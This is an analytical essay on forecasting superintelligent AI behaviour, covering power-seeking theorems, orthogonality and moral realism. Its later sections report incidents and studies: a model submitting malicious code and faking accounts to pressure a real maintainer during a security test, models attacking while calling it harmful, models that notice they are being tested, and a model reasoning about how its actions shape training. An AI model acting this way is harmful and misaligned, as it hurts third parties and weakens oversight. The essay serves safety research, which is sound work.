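A bias towards acts that leave more choices for later is different from a wish to survive, and can lead a system to risk its own destruction. Imagine a system that can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again after each round it survives, up to ten rounds. It has eleven possible plans, and ten of them start with pulling the trigger. If all the plans were equally likely, the system would probably pull it. Gallow also notes that a more likely act may still be unlikely. People asked for a number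 up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra range extends in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept at least some risk to reach it.

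Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving system can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Russian roulette doesn't, because anyone who pulls the trigger gives up the option of certain survival.

Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the rest at a sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, than in the second, where it has a five in six chance of avoiding it. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting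 that outcome is a half instead of a third.

The difficulty disappears for a system that could gain nearly total control, because whatever its goal, no position is better than having the power to bring about any outcome. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about a system with a good chance of such control than about one among strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

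### From wanting power to taking it from people

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his goals, but he doesn't try to earn it because he values the time it would take more. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

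People sometimes reply that gathering resources would cost a superintelligence much less than it costs us. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires. He is right about costs such as harm to other people, which matter only to a system that cares about those people. But a system that needed less energy and time than we do to build a machine would have more of both left for almost any other goal.

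One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines polite friends ordering a pizza. Each would agree to anyone else's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not yield. A prediction that a system will disempower people must therefore include a premise about how far the system's goals differ from ours.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim that a system will protect its goals. It argues that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. Someone who stops wanting to learn French makes no mistake by not buying a textbook. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that AI systems will plausibly judge the future by their present values, as people roughly do. A father who wants his children to be safe in twenty years has a reason to avoid a drug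 that would make him stop caring about them. Whether a system would protect its goals therefore depends on whether those goals concern the future in this way.

### What every general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves, without using psychology, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world, meaning information about what its actions lead to.

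The proof recovers this information from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and we offer the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 pushes. The first is that the door opens at most 40 times, and the second is that it opens more than 40 times. A competent agent chooses the second. If we repeat the offer with a higher threshold each time, the agent will switch to the first goal at about 70. Anyone who sees the switch can work out how often the door opens, so the agent must contain that information. Goals with more pushes reveal the figure more precisely.

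*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and randomness. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators. The theorem doesn't require a general agent to contain a picture of its surroundings.

This is an all-agents result, so it applies to minds far beyond ours as long as they are general in the theorem's sense. If such a system can achieve many goals in a world that includes its off switch, it will contain the information that pressing the switch stops it. We therefore can't rely on a general system failing to notice what Omohundro noticed about the chess robot, although the theorem doesn't show what the system wants.

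### The premise about training

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the power-seeking theorems to trained systems. It predicts that these systems will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on. The prediction depends on an assumption about minds, because training might not produce a system that pursues any such goal.

The forecast depends on training producing goals that last. A system that answered each question without caring about the next would have nothing to protect. The goals must also extend beyond the immediate task. Gallow imagines a system that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building laboratories or gathering resources would delay the milk, so the system would have a reason to avoid both.

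Finally, the forecast requires goals to be distributed roughly as the theorems assume. The robot with nine rooms stays on 90 per cent of the time if all swaps of its scores are equally likely. But if 99 per cent of robots are successfully trained to score "off" highest whenever someone asks them to stop, at most 1 per cent will refuse. The theorem is true in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from training.

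People disagree about which case is more realistic. Developers often reward something close to what they want, but not exactly it. Thorstad mentions a system that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and instead earned its reward by turning the red block on its end. He thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems learn from more varied data, and points out that language models understand moral objections to a harmful plan. But a system could understand an objection without being moved by it, just as a fraudster can know why fraud is wrong and still commit it. The power-seeking theorems can't settle which case is more realistic, though experiments on present models can provide some evidence.

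A system will probably gather resources and resist interference if it effectively pursues a lasting, far-reaching goal, can easily gain a great deal of control, and places little value on leaving people in charge. This conditional claim is fairly secure. The modelling objection weakens it only slightly, because the claim doesn't require us to foresee the system's plans. It is a result about idealised agents, but greater intelligence would usually bring a system closer to the ideal.

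More specific versions of the prediction are weaker because a system might act in ways the model doesn't include. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so a system might let people switch off one machine while it kept running on another. The system would still be protecting its goal, but the prediction that it will resist every shutdown would be wrong.

The unconditional forecast that the superintelligences people actually build will seek power depends mainly on an assumption about minds. Developers can change whether that assumption is true by building the systems differently.

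## Predictions that rest on assumptions about minds

Many forecasts ignore training and go straight from great intelligence to a particular character. Five of them are especially common.

| Prediction | What it assumes | What would be a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| It will be kind | Understanding right and wrong makes a mind act better | A system that can explain why an act is wrong and does it anyway |
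| It will find us boring and leave us alone | It gets bored, and a mind with no interest in us won't hurt us | A system that floods a valley without checking who lives there |
| It will want to rule | Great ability brings ambition | A brilliant physicist who never seeks office |
| It will revolt against its goals | It has some other standard by which those goals look bad | A system with only one goal |
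| It will keep its makers' values | The makers succeed in giving it their values, and the values last | A system that learned something close to those values |

The prediction that far smarter systems will be kind depends on a question in moral philosophy, and the prediction that they will share their makers' values depends on engineering. People who predict boredom, ambition or rebellion usually assume that these human traits come with intelligence.

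### Feynman and the park benches

In 1998 Nielsen questioned the assumption that superintelligent machines would take control of everything people care about controlling, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. Feynman's example refutes the claim that intelligence always brings ambition, but it is weak evidence about how often it does. Running would also have taken him years of campaigning, with poor odds of winning. But a system that could gain control with little effort might do so without any ambition, because control is useful for most goals.

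Nielsen also compared people with bacteria. Either could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, and he thought superintelligent machines might similarly occupy a niche that people don't use. This is a better argument for indifference than the one from boredom, because it depends on whether machines and people compete for resources. But indifference would protect us only while we weren't in the way. People kill bacteria whenever they clean a kitchen, without any wish to rule them.

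Boredom probably helps animals by getting them to stop doing things that no longer teach or feed them. A designer could give a machine something similar or leave it out. Some programs earn a reward for seeing things they can't predict, and can get stuck in front of a simulated television that shows random pictures. A person would soon walk away, but the program keeps earning rewards because it never learns to predict the next picture. So even if a superintelligence could get bored, we wouldn't know what would bore it.

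Bostrom rejected the prediction of revolt in the same discussion, because he thought that a tendency to drop one's goals for something worthier was at most a law of human psychology. If his maximiser of park benches considered giving up benches, it would judge the idea by how many benches would result, and reject it. It has no earlier wish to return to, unlike a rebelling slave, who wanted freedom before anyone gave him orders. A trained system might have several conflicting tendencies, and one could overcome another in a way that looked like revolt. To predict that, we would need to know what training had produced.

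Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build the bench-maker. He argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it arrived, and expect the world to settle into whatever state best satisfied one of those values. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is much less reassuring, because it explains at length how easily the creators could make that mistake.

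### Would a wiser mind be kinder?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A planner searches for actions that lead to the outcomes it ranks highest, and the search works the same way whatever the ranking. Deep Blue's search, for example, would work the same way if the sign of its evaluation function were reversed. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show that a cruel or pointless goal is likely.

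The best case against it comes from moral realists, who think that some acts are wrong whatever anyone believes about them. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, about 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view. To get from realism to a kind superintelligence, someone needs all of these premises:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion.
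2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, that motive would outweigh any others.
5. The moral truths require it to treat people well.

The philosopher Michael Smith defended the link between moral judgement and motive with the example of a voter who plans to vote for one party because he thinks it is right to do so. If a friend convinces him that the other party deserves his vote, he will normally want to vote for that one without further persuasion, so moral understanding seems to bring the motive with it.

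An example from Derek Parfit suggests that goals themselves can be mistaken. He imagined a man who cares about his own pain, except pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt. He has made no error of fact or calculation, yet he seems to be overlooking an obvious reason to avoid the agony. If some goals are errors of this kind, a good enough reasoner might correct them as it would correct a mistake in arithmetic.

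Bostrom replied that such a man may be irrational but still intelligent in the sense that matters for a forecast, since he could still design bridges or win wars. The reply seems right, because developers select systems for what they can do. A realist could answer that no mind can become very capable without learning to revise its goals when it sees good reasons, but nobody has shown this.

Some people seem to know that an act is wrong and not care, which also weakens the link between moral judgement and motive. Philosophers who defend the link often reply that by "wrong" such people only mean "what others call wrong". If so, a superintelligence could use the word in the same way, predict everyone's moral opinions perfectly and never be moved by them.

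Even a well-motivated system might not be kind to us. If only the total amount of happiness mattered morally, a superintelligence might replace people with beings that are easier to please. The modelling objection is especially strong here, because the moral truths might involve concepts that people cannot form. So even if realists are right about ethics, they could still be wrong about how a superintelligence will treat us.

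### Three ways to predict goals

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's behaviour could be predictable even if the orthogonality thesis is true. He gives three ways to predict it, each of which needs different evidence.

One way to predict a system's behaviour is from its design. If engineers can give a system a lasting goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, even before they build it. We need evidence that the system learned the intended goal and will keep it as it becomes more capable. Good behaviour during training is not enough evidence, because systems with different goals can behave alike. Suppose one robot has learned to put dirty cups in the dishwasher, and another has learned to make the table look empty to its camera. Both may use the dishwasher during training, but the second might put the cups in a cupboard if someone leaves one open.

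A second route is inheritance from a human template. A detailed computer copy of someone's brain might keep that person's motives, even after engineers made it far smarter. Bostrom warned that copying or enhancement could corrupt the motives. Researchers could give the person and the copy the same choices and compare their answers, but the comparison would mean less once the copy was much more intelligent. They would also need to know how the person behaves with great power, which few people have ever had. Today's language models fit this route only loosely, because they learn from human writing that describes what people want but don't share the bodies and childhoods that made people want it.

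Forecasters' remaining option is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require them to know the system's particular goal. They still need evidence that the system has lasting, far-reaching goals and a good chance of gaining control.

### A model that knew better

Developers can now observe how AI models behave instead of guessing. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, led to one of the most detailed studies. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's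 software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the incident, the model had described its target as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the model (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, 2026). They returned to the point just before it submitted the code and edited the summary it used as a record of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

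After about four additions, the model's answers usually stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where their answers described the attack as harmful. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

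These results are evidence against the view that a system able to recognise harm will avoid it. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an act will cause from giving that knowledge weight when choosing what to do. Mythos 5 apparently had the knowledge but gave it too little weight.

A philosopher who thinks moral judgement motivates could reply that a correct answer to a question isn't a sincere judgement. The model's excuses give this reply some support. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often argued that he was simulated because his project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured that conclusion. It is unclear why the model would need excuses if knowledge of harm had no influence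 on it. But training could also have rewarded excuses that let a model finish its task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something close to this.

The attack doesn't support the predictions of ambition or revolt either. The researchers think the model was probably trying to complete its assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish. In a review of other incidents, Anthropic similarly found biased reasoning and reckless pursuit of narrow tasks. A system can evidently try to harm people without wanting to rule them or to reject its instructions.

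### A model that considered its own training

Another finding concerns whether systems will protect their goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading records of ordinary tests at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The tests didn't mention training, and nobody had tried to prompt this reasoning.

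GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted, which fits the prediction that a system will keep its makers' values. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change those goals, and then pursue them after release. The finding shows that a present model can think about preserving its goals, but not which goals a future model would preserve. Højmark and Newman suspect that the model developed this habit by trying to work out what training would reward.

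### From present models to far stronger ones

If intelligence led to kindness, more capable models should attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each, and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
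| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, so greater capability doesn't always make behaviour worse. Neither pattern shows what a superintelligence would do.

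A model may behave well only because it lacks opportunities. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. A stronger system would overcome more of these obstacles, so it could behave much worse even with the same goals.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would act as its developers intended. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models have better goals or are better at recognising tests. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones. OpenAI found that some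 models' reasoning about tests and rewards became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

Even a perfect test record is limited evidence that a model is safe. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs, but a model that delivered it 1 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of the same record, if the runs were independent. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 10,000 attacks. This calculation assumes that the later tasks resemble the tests and that the model doesn't change, and a forecast about a superintelligence can't assume either.

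Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* is more hopeful about using today's choices to predict how future models will behave. It argues that the standards developers set now will strongly influence the behaviour of much more powerful models, even though OpenAI intends its written standards to apply only up to three months ahead and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. The argument is plausible, since developers often build on what they already have. But behaviour can change quickly even if the standards don't, as the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests.

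Developers can test some of these assumptions as systems improve. To test whether intelligence brings kindness, they could give the same moral training to models of different ability and compare their conduct in situations that the models take to be real. To test whether values last, they could check whether a goal from early training survives later training. Højmark and Newman recommend looking for reasoning about training during the training itself, rather than waiting for the finished model. Researchers could also publish a forecast before each new model's tests, so that nobody could adjust the theory afterwards.

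Several correct forecasts in a row would be good evidence about the next model if it were only slightly more capable and trained in a similar way. They would be much weaker evidence about a system far more capable than any tested so far. The modelling objection therefore applies most strongly to predictions about a superintelligence's character, because they depend directly on what its mind is like.
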